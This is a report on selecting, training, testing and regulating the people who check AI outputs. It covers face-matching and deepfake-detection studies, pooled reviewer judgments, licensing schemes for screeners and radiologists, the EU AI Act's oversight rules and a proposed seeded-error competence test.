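The best predictor of a student's score was their score on the same task a week earlier, with different faces (a correlation of 0.60). The correlation was 0.46 for the Glasgow test and 0.41 for a test of memory for faces. A questionnaire about the students' own ability predicted scores as well as the memory test did. People often overestimate their skill with faces, but their ratings can still put them in roughly the right order.

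The choice of test can change who is selected. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes seven people with extraordinary ability. Three of them beat a comparison group on one face-matching test and five on another, but only two did so on both. Test scores may also be a poor guide to performance on a different task. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super‐recognizers*, cite a correlation of only 0.18 between scores on standard face tests and the ability to spot a person in a crowd.

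A more general talent may help with some visual tasks. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* reports that people who were good at recognising objects of all kinds were also better at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, even after adjustment for age, gender and general intelligence. The talent probably has limits, though, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* concludes that detecting fake faces and detecting fake voices are not a single ability. A hospital could find out whether object recognition predicts skill at reading scans by testing trainees before they start and comparing their scores with their later results.

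### How much selection can add

Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a selection test with a short formula:

expected gain = r × i × SD

Here r is the correlation between test scores and later performance, SD is the standard deviation of performance among applicants, and i is how many standard deviations the average hire scored above the average applicant on the test. If scores follow a normal curve and the employer hires the top fifth, i is 1.40.

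Suppose r is 0.5 and applicants' catch rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Hiring the top fifth would raise the average catch rate by 0.5 × 1.40 × 12, or 8.4 points. If the average applicant catches 50% of errors, the people hired would catch about 58%.

The gain shrinks quickly when few people apply. The table keeps the same illustrative values for r and SD.

| Applicants and posts | i | Expected gain in catch rate |
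|---|---|---|
| Many applicants, top fifth hired | 1.40 | 8.4 points |
| 10 applicants for 2 posts | 1.27 | 7.6 points |
| 5 applicants for 1 post | 1.16 | 7.0 points |
| 2 applicants for 1 post | 0.56 | 3.4 points |
| 6 applicants for 5 posts | 0.25 | 1.5 points |
| As many applicants as posts | 0 | None |

A hospital with six radiologists to choose from and five posts to fill would gain very little from even a good test, because it could reject only one of them. A poor test would also gain little, even with a large pool of applicants. With a correlation of 0.18, hiring the top fifth would add only 3 points.

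Ramon and colleagues simulated the hiring of face-matching specialists and got similar results. With a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rose by about 8 points if the employer hired only people who scored at least one standard deviation above average, and by about 12 points if it required two. But only two or three applicants in 100 would meet the stricter standard, and the researchers consider 0.5 an upper estimate for existing tests. A gain of 8 points would cut the error rate from 25% to 17%, leaving about two thirds of the mistakes.

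The same formula works for d', which is a safer basis for hiring than the catch rate alone.

### Courses that changed little

Many agencies treat attendance at a face-matching course as proof of competence. Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven such courses used by police, passport and border agencies, and found that only one cited research to support any of its material. They then tested four of the courses.

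Two one-hour online courses and the half-day course made no measurable difference. After the three-day course, trainees scored higher on the Glasgow test but did not improve on photographs like those in real police cases. They got 72% of these right, compared with 71% for students who had not taken the course.

Nearly all the staff who took the half-day course thought it had made them more accurate, but 31% of a comparison group thought the same of their course in conflict resolution.

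Narrower instruction may help more. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* cites another study by Towler and others, in which people learned to focus on the most useful parts of the face, such as the ears, and became 6% more accurate.

Researchers have also had little success in training people who check written work. In one trial, they planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 peer reviewers. The reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Some reviewers then attended a workshop or worked through a self-teaching package, but they improved only modestly. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the averages for the three papers ranged from 2.58 to about 3.

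*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers and finds that training, mentoring and feedback did not improve their reports. The results varied between trials and the margin of error was wide, so a modest benefit is possible. Reviewers have to know how a trial should work to notice what a paper has left out, and a short workshop may not be enough to teach them that.

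### Practice with planted weapons

Weatherford and colleagues noted that training has been more promising in airport security than in passport control. Screeners practise on a computer and can become familiar with most knives and guns, because these come in a limited range of shapes, whereas passport officers see a new face every time.

Some airports keep giving screeners practice during real shifts through threat-image projection, a kind of seeded error. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it.

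Planted weapons also make targets more common. The hypothetical screener in the earlier table caught 2% of fakes when 1 document in 400 was fake but 46% when 1 in 10 was, so planted fakes could raise the catch rate without any gain in skill. Planting enough to reach 1 in 10 would take up almost a tenth of the screener's time, and planting fewer would help less.

How well the method works depends on how realistic the planted items are. If an inserted knife has unnaturally sharp edges, screeners may learn to spot the insertion instead of the knife. Planting bugs in an agent's code could cause the same problem if the bugs don't look like the agent's own.

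### Teaching people to spot AI-generated faces

Several groups of researchers have recently trained people to recognise AI-generated images. Mistaking a fake image for a real one can cause disruption. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected a railway bridge in Lancaster, because a fake picture showed the bridge badly damaged.

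Without training, people often do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated faces, because these faces tend to look average and familiar, which people take as signs of a real person. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute lesson on visible flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth. The lesson included ten practice faces with feedback.

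| Participants | Fake faces caught | d' | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Training improved ordinary people's performance, but only to the level of guessing. The lesson helped ordinary and talented participants by amounts that did not differ significantly, so training and natural talent seem to add to each other. Trained participants took almost twice as long over each face. Gray and colleagues recruited separate groups for the trained and untrained versions and did not test anyone again later.

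A lesson about flaws can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 184 people judged 16 faces, took either a lesson or a coffee break, and then judged 16 more. After the lesson, people caught 79% of the fakes, up from 57%, but they also wrongly flagged 37% of the real faces, up from 22%. The coffee-break group's results hardly changed.

By these averages, the lesson raised d' only from about 0.9 to 1.1, while the criterion fell from 0.3 to −0.2, which means people mainly became more willing to call a face fake. Their overall accuracy after the lesson was 71%, compared with 68% for the people who had taken a break instead, a difference that could be due to chance.

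Kamali and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 32 American intelligence analysts. After a 30-minute lesson, the analysts' accuracy at telling real images from fakes rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (uncertainty range about 3 to 15 points). Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, which implies a gain of only about 4 on fakes. The lesson warned analysts not to rely too much on any single clue, which may have stopped them from rejecting a real photograph over one odd detail. But every analyst took the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images.

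Other researchers teach people to use their overall impression of a face. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a 15- to 20-minute course, which teaches that proportionate, familiar and highly polished faces are more likely to be fake and that memorable ones are more likely to be real. The course also tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which are poor clues.

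*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people. Participants did worse than guessing before training and better than guessing after it. They caught more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so they had not simply become more suspicious. People who took a shortened version of the training were still better than guessing 20 days later. A computer model that used the same clues was 94% accurate, which was better than the trainees.

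*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, with a course on six qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and how distinctive a face is. Accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour, according to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, and a second team in Canada got an equally large improvement.

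Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up, in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They trained and tested 524 people, then retested 342 of them five months later. Accuracy had not fallen significantly, but the people who came back may have been the most interested in the subject, so the other 182 could have forgotten more.

### When the next model makes different mistakes

Guo and colleagues also examined 100 faces from each of five image generators to find flaws that a person could learn to see. Three of the generators were GANs, an older type of image model, and the other two were Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5.

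| Flaw | StyleGAN3 (a GAN) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 20–50% of faces | None | None |
| Hair merging with skin | Over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Abnormal pattern in the skin | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| Hair too smooth | None | 20–50% | 20–50% |

In the experiment, lessons on one model's flaws generally produced larger gains than a general lesson did. Someone who had learned to check teeth and skin patterns would do well on faces from StyleGAN3 but find nothing wrong with faces from GPT-5. Faces from newer models were not always harder to detect, so an overseer's accuracy could rise or fall when a model was updated.

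The other trials mostly don't settle whether training transfers. The Southampton researchers used faces from a single generator, StyleGAN2. Dawel says in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that her team still has to find out whether its training works on other kinds of AI faces. In the coffee-break experiment, trained people went from catching 25% of GAN faces to 63%, but they gained little on faces from a newer type of generator. They had already caught 89% of those, so they had little room to improve, and each half of the test included only four faces of each kind.

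A company could give its overseers a short lesson on each new model's weaknesses, but somebody would first have to find those weaknesses. This is easier for faces than for text, where mistakes are less visible. A lesson on a language model would have to cover which kinds of question the model gets wrong and how to check its answers.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People might also resist an AI's mistakes better if they committed to an answer first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. The participants then saw an AI's ratings, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points.

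Participants could often tell that something was wrong. Given one altered rating and one sound rating, they would have agreed less with the altered one about 77% of the time (a d' of about 1). On the unaltered ratings, the AI's comments helped them reduce their average error from 0.87 points to 0.73. But the researchers had consulted those comments when deciding the correct ratings, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

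Everyone in this study answered before seeing the AI's ratings, so the study can't show whether answering first helped. The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment gained almost nothing from answering first. A hospital may still want radiologists to record their own answer first, because those answers show how well they do without the AI.

### When feedback helps and when it misleads

Feedback can improve people's work without making them more confident. The programmers who checked a coding agent fixed many more hidden defects after seeing their results, but felt about as sure as before. The courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed all included exercises with feedback, yet most staff on the half-day course wrongly believed they had improved.

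One reason may be that a few results are easy to explain away. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each verdict but right only 75% of the time expects one mistake in ten cases and makes two or three, which could be bad luck. Over 100 cases, the same reviewer expects ten mistakes and makes about 25, which is harder to put down to luck. To correct their confidence, reviewers probably need to record it for each verdict and compare it with a long run of results.

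Confidence and accuracy can also rise together, as they did in the trial by Guo and colleagues. Calibration may not have improved in that trial, though, because confidence could have risen faster than accuracy, as it did for the invented reviewer between years one and five.

The content of the feedback matters too. In some of the peer-review trials, reviewers received only the editor's rating of their report, and the editor may have missed the same errors they did. A list of the errors they missed would be more useful.

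Even complete feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse, as it did in an earlier study by some of Weatherford's team. For example, an officer might check 1,000 documents, five of them fake, and catch two fakes, miss three and wrongly flag 20 genuine documents. With accurate feedback after every decision, the officer would learn of 20 false alarms and only three misses. An officer who gave each error equal weight would become less suspicious and miss more fakes.

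A supervisor could instead report the results separately: "You caught two of five fakes and cleared 975 of 995 genuine documents." Five fakes are still too few to measure a catch rate well.

### Combining several people's verdicts

An organisation can also get better decisions from people of ordinary skill by combining their judgments. Balsdon and colleagues averaged the ratings that students had given separately to the same pairs of faces. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Accuracy rose from 0.873 for one student to 0.941 for three, and was higher still, at 0.963, for three students chosen by test.

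The benefit depends on how often people make the same mistakes. If n people have equal skill and the random errors in their ratings have a correlation of ρ (rho), the d' of their average is

d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

By a rough conversion, pooling three students' judgments raised d', a measure of how well they could discriminate, from about 1.6 to 2.2. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have reached 2.8. The result fits a correlation of about 0.3 between their errors.

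The table uses the formula to calculate the share of wrong outputs that hypothetical reviewers catch. The reviewers have a d' of 1.5 and set their criterion so that the group flags 10% of correct outputs as wrong.

| Reviewers | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Some shared errors (ρ = 0.3) | Mostly shared errors (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| 3 | 91% | 78% | 63% |
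| 8 | Almost 100% | 87% | 64% |

When reviewers share some errors, three of them catch 19 points more than one. That is over twice the gain from hiring the top fifth in the earlier example, but it takes three times the work. An organisation might therefore use three reviewers only for decisions where a miss would do serious harm. Balsdon and colleagues found little benefit beyond eight people, as expected from the formula, because averaging cannot remove mistakes that everyone makes.

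Reviewers who have all seen the same AI suggestion may be closer to the last column. If the AI misses a tumour and all three radiologists search less carefully as a result, the second and third radiologists add little. This is a better reason to ask reviewers for their answers before they see the AI's or each other's.

Pooling judgements can even do harm if most people do worse than guessing. Three untrained people with a d' of −0.49 and unrelated errors would have a combined d' of −0.85, so such a group would need training first. Worse-than-chance performance may help to explain the mixed results with AI-generated faces. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which pooling improved detection and another in which it gave ordinary people no advantage.

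For written work, a journal could combine reviewers' lists of errors instead of averaging their ratings. If each of three reviewers had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64% of the errors. In practice they would probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The editor would also have to check three sets of complaints, some of them mistaken.

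People may also learn from working together. Towler and colleagues cite a study in which people who were poor at matching faces were more accurate in later tests after working with someone better at it.

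## What licences and laws now require of people who check machines

Most employers can decide for themselves whether to test or train their overseers, but in a few older professions regulators set rules for who may do the work, such as searching bags at an airport, reading mammograms or running a nuclear reactor. The rules require some mix of work experience, knowledge, and performance on cases with known answers, which is the only one of the three that can show what share of problems a person catches.

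### Airport screeners

As first published, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires security staff who operate X-ray equipment at airports in the European Union to pass a standardised image test before they qualify. They must recertify at least every three years by passing the image test again and having their performance at work evaluated. A screener who does not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses the right to do the job.

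Screeners also have to practise between tests, either on a computer for at least six hours every six months or through threat-image projection during real shifts.

The European Commission does not publish the most sensitive security measures, so outsiders cannot fully assess the scheme. It has also amended the regulation several times. A 2025 amendment dealt partly with training, certification and recertification, so some of these details may have changed.

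CASRA's *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* (2019) describes a test that airports can use for certification. CASRA developed the test with former X-ray operators and psychologists, and reports a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) above 0.85. This measures how consistently the questions rank people, with 1 as the maximum. At 0.85, the random error in one person's score is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is small enough to tell strong screeners from weak ones but too large to rank people with similar scores.

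A reliable test could still poorly predict how screeners perform at work, where weapons are far rarer and therefore easier to miss. Evaluating each screener's work helps to make up for this, especially if the evaluation includes results from the projected weapons.

### Mammogram readers

American rules for mammogram readers mostly set minimum numbers of cases. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a doctor must read 240 mammograms under supervision to qualify, and then at least 960 every 24 months. The doctor also needs 15 credits of continuing education every three years. Anyone who falls short must read under supervision again before returning to independent work.

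The minimum of 960 mammograms over two years comes to 480 a year. If 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer and a doctor catches 85% of cancers, a doctor who reads only the minimum will see two or three cancers a year and miss one about every three years, which is very little experience of the mistake that matters most. Clinics must compare each doctor's results with biopsy findings at least once a year, but the rules do not set a minimum catch rate.

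A minimum caseload may not ensure skill either, since the American studies of caseload disagreed about whether reading more mammograms improves performance.

Britain's breast screening programme expects readers to assess about 5,000 cases a year and also tests them through a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they judge two sets of 60 difficult cases each year. The sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Readers learn which cancers they missed and how they compare with their colleagues. A poor score leads to follow-up and support, but does not automatically end a reader's right to work.

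There is some evidence that such tests reflect real work. In Australia, Soh and colleagues (2015) compared radiologists' scores on a mammogram test set with audits of their clinical results, and found that some correlated well. A screening programme would still need to check which scores on its own test predict missed cancers.

### Reactor operators and forensic examiners

Reactor operators watch a highly automated system and have to act when it fails, so their work resembles oversight of AI. To get a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of which takes place in a simulator. The licence lasts six years, during which they take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Those who fail may have to retrain before they return to licensed duties.

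Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before their licence becomes active again. The rules require recent practice as well as good performance.

Simulators let examiners test people on emergencies they may never face at work. They also give operators the practice that Bainbridge warned automation takes away. But serious accidents are so rare that nobody can check directly whether operators with higher scores prevent more of them.

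Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, in which examiners analyse samples whose source the organisers know. The FBI's standards for DNA laboratories require each analyst to take an external test twice a year. If an analyst makes a serious error, the laboratory has to investigate and correct the cause, and may take the analyst off casework in the meantime.

Examiners usually know when they are taking a test, so they may be more careful than they are with ordinary cases. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended working towards tests hidden among real cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center already uses such tests. They are a form of seeded error and measure how examiners perform in their ordinary work.

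### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

German law licenses a type of AI overseer. A driverless vehicle on a public road there needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely. If the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle, it stops safely and can propose a manoeuvre, such as driving around a parked lorry. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to allow it.

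Germany's 2022 regulation requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as a degree in vehicle or electrical engineering, along with training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. It does not set a pass mark for recognising a dangerous manoeuvre. An engineer who understands why the vehicle stopped may still miss the cyclist behind the lorry.

The table compares these schemes.

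| Role | What the rules demand | Interval | If the person falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray screener, EU | Image test and evaluation of work | At least every 3 years | Loses the right to screen |
| Mammogram reader, US | 960 cases and continuing education | 24 months for cases, 36 for education | Supervised reading |
| Mammogram reader, Britain | About 5,000 cases and two test sets | Every year | Follow-up and support |
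| Reactor operator, US | Operating test, written examination and minimum shifts | 1 year, 2 years and 3 months | Retraining or supervised shifts |
| DNA analyst, US | External proficiency test | Twice a year | Investigation, possible removal from casework |
| Technical supervisor, Germany | Qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence | No recurring test of judgment | Cannot serve |

None of these regulators accepts years in the profession as enough. The American mammography rules rely most on experience, but even they count recent cases, so a radiologist with thirty years' experience who has stopped reading mammograms no longer qualifies.

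### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. The Act divides oversight duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it.

Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

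Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Someone can define it correctly in a quiz and then follow a wrong suggestion ten minutes later. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix most of the hidden defects despite a warning about the automatic checks.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty will also be hard to enforce. In their view, the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time an overseer has for each case.

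Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

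The Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of genuine ones. If two such officers checked each photograph and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept roughly 2% of the fraudulent photographs, but at least one would reject about 12% of the genuine ones. The real gain from a second check would be smaller, because officers share some mistakes. Unless somebody tests them, two people who are poor at matching faces could satisfy the rule as easily as two experts.

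The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

An organisation that breaches its duties as a deployer under Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act does not provide for an individual overseer to fail a test or lose a licence.

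### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that Article 26(2) still has the same requirement for competence, training and authority.

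The dates changed much more, as the official text in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) shows.

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, wording | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Article 4, date | In force since 2 February 2025 | New wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
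| Articles 14 and 26(2), wording | Competence, training and authority; awareness of automation bias | Unchanged |
| Articles 14 and 26(2), uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26(2), AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new Article 4 adds that organisations do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union says a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and had burdened smaller firms in particular. A company can therefore comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some staff learn little from it.

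The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A hospital in the EU that buys an AI tool for reading scans may therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) until August 2028.

If a provider first sold a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules, including those on oversight, apply only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Frequent updates could bring many AI tools under the rules sooner, depending on which updates count as significant.

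The European Union also gave the Commission power to limit some requirements for AI in regulated products where product law already offers equal protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. A medical device maker might one day follow different design rules for oversight, but the hospital would still need competent overseers.

### Competence without a definition

The AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary competence" but does not specify whether that means skill at the underlying task, knowledge of AI or an ability to catch the system's errors. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A hospital could therefore offer a radiologist's twenty years of service as evidence of competence.

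VDE, a German engineering association, reads "competence" in Article 26(2) as competence under Article 4. If that is right, the 2026 amendments have made the requirement even vaguer, since Article 4 no longer calls for a sufficient level of AI literacy. But Article 26(2) does not mention Article 4, and a person may know a lot about AI without being able to read a scan. A court could well conclude that an overseer must understand both AI and the work it is used for.

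The European Commission has been reluctant to be more precise about literacy. Its *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original Article 4, explains that employers do not have to measure what their staff know or obtain certificates for them, and that an internal record of training is enough. But the Commission warns that asking people to read the instructions may not be sufficient, and that penalties are more likely if poor training leads to an incident.

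According to the same answers, people with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as AI literate, depending on the tool and their qualification. This assumption is sensible for technical knowledge but risky for oversight, because in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI did no better than those who claimed less.

When officials asked whether it had considered other ways to reduce the burden on companies, the European Commission replied that specifying Article 4 further would be "challenging", and it preferred voluntary guidance. A good argument for guidance is that a bank clerk who checks loan decisions and a surgeon who supervises a robot need very different skills. But a law can require a test without setting the same questions for everyone, as the rules for airport screeners do.

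Official guidance may eventually settle what competence means for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission's guidelines on these systems to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) said that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers were still to come. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

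According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked to document how they comply with Article 26(2) on human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart can show that an overseer has authority, but not that they can find mistakes.

### American rules and international standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to asking for a test. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In provision MAP 3.4, NIST asks them to define, assess and document processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness. The provision also mentions relevant technical standards and certifications.

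NIST leaves the definition of proficiency to the organisation, so an organisation could follow MAP 3.4 by measuring how many seeded errors each overseer catches or by giving everyone a quiz. Under a separate provision, MAP 3.5, organisations should document their processes for human oversight.

California has instead defined what counts as human involvement. Rules from the state's privacy agency apply to businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out.

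These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it would not count.

This definition covers a reviewer's knowledge, effort and power, but not how often the reviewer is right, so a reviewer can meet every condition and still catch very few errors. The rules also give businesses a reason to overstate how involved their reviewers are, since a business with a qualifying reviewer avoids the duties altogether.

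British law is less specific. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people extra rights over significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, but the Act does not set a standard of competence for the reviewer.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, also leaves each organisation to decide what competence its staff need. The organisation must then make sure that staff have it through appropriate education, training or experience, so an auditor could accept long service as evidence of competence. A certificate under the standard covers the organisation's management system, not the skill of any one overseer.

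More specific standards have been slow to arrive. ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, were both still drafts in 2025. In July 2026 the EU was still citing the delay in standards as a reason for postponing its rules on high-risk AI.

| Rule | What it asks for | Is competence defined? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | No |
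| EU AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Two people with competence, training and authority | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | Literacy only, in general terms |
| NIST, MAP 3.4 | Processes for proficiency, assessed and documented | Left to the organisation |
| California | Ability to interpret the output, analysis and authority | In part, with no measure of accuracy |
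| Britain, 2025 Act | Meaningful human involvement | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competence from education, training or experience | Left to the organisation |

### Certificates for individuals

Several organisations now sell or give away certificates in AI. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as AI law, risk management and how organisations should develop and use AI. ISACA, an association for technology auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Its exam is also multiple-choice.

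These examinations test knowledge and some judgment about written scenarios. They may be a good way to choose someone to write a company's AI policy or audit its records. But they do not measure how many errors a candidate catches, or how many correct outputs they reject, when checking a long series of real AI outputs.

Cheaper certificates concentrate on AI literacy. Open Cognition Commons' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ten free online courses that take about 13 hours in total. People who score at least 80% in an assessment can download a certificate. The provider calls it documented proof of AI literacy under Article 4, but not an accredited industry certificate. Users do not log in, and the provider does not store personal data on its server, so it could not confirm to an employer who took the test.

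A course of this kind can teach people useful facts, such as that language models invent sources. But it may not keep them from accepting a plausible mistake, since flawed advice misled physicians in the Pakistani trial even after a 20-hour course on AI.

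## How a competence test for AI overseers could work

Airport screeners have to pass an image test to keep their jobs, but few people who oversee AI face anything similar. An employer could build such a test with methods researchers already use in experiments. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. A hospital doctor checks each draft against the patient's records before sending it.

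### Choosing and planting the errors

The hospital first has to decide which errors matter. If the test counted all errors equally, a doctor could pass by catching forty clumsy sentences while missing ten wrong doses, any of which could kill a patient.

The best seeded errors are mistakes the system has actually made, which the hospital can collect from complaints and audits. If it has too few, someone must create more. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, calls for establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known error. It also calls for quoted evidence of where the error lies, so a doctor who rejects a draft because of its tone should get no credit for catching the wrong dose in it.

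The hospital then mixes, say, 50 altered drafts with 200 correct ones. Someone needs to check that the 200 are correct too, because a doctor who flags a real mistake among them would lose marks for a false alarm. The doctor approves or flags each draft, explains any flag, and states how likely the verdict is to be right. The table shows three invented results.

| Invented results | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
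|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged, of 50 | 40 | 45 | 32 |
| Correct drafts flagged, of 200 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| d' | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Doctor B catches the most errors but is worst at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Doctor C is best at this, but flags so few drafts that more than a third of the errors get through. If C were willing to flag 10% of correct drafts, as A does, C would catch about 87% of the wrong ones. C may therefore need only new instructions and a retest, while B needs more skill.

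### Setting the pass mark

The right pass mark depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in every 1,000 drafts. The next table shows the total harm from each doctor's mistakes, counting one false alarm as one unit of harm.

| Harm per 1,000 drafts | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | No overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | 139 | 317 | 92 | 200 |
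| A miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 299 | 397 | 380 | 1,000 |
| A miss is as bad as 500 false alarms | 1,099 | 797 | 1,820 | 5,000 |

A different doctor is best in each row. In the first row, B does more harm than having no overseer, because B rejects 297 correct drafts. The hospital should decide how harmful a miss is before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, it may be tempted to set the pass mark at whatever its current staff can reach.

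A simpler approach is for the hospital to decide how many missed errors it can tolerate. If it can accept three per 1,000 drafts, its overseers need a catch rate of at least 70%. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, so that nobody can pass by flagging everything.

Confidence is harder to mark, because the test contains far more errors than ordinary work does. In the test, 40 of doctor A's 60 flags are right (67%). At work, where only 1% of drafts are wrong, about 7% of A's flags would be right with the same skill and criterion. A doctor who is perfectly calibrated in the test could therefore be badly overconfident at work. The hospital can still use the test to see whether a doctor is more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones, and check calibration against results from live work.

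### How many errors a test needs

A catch rate from a short test is only a rough estimate. Its margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors. If a doctor catches 80% of 50 errors, the margin is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take 246 errors.

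The next table shows how often people would pass if the mark were 70%.

| True catch rate | Pass with 10 errors | Pass with 50 errors | Pass with 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

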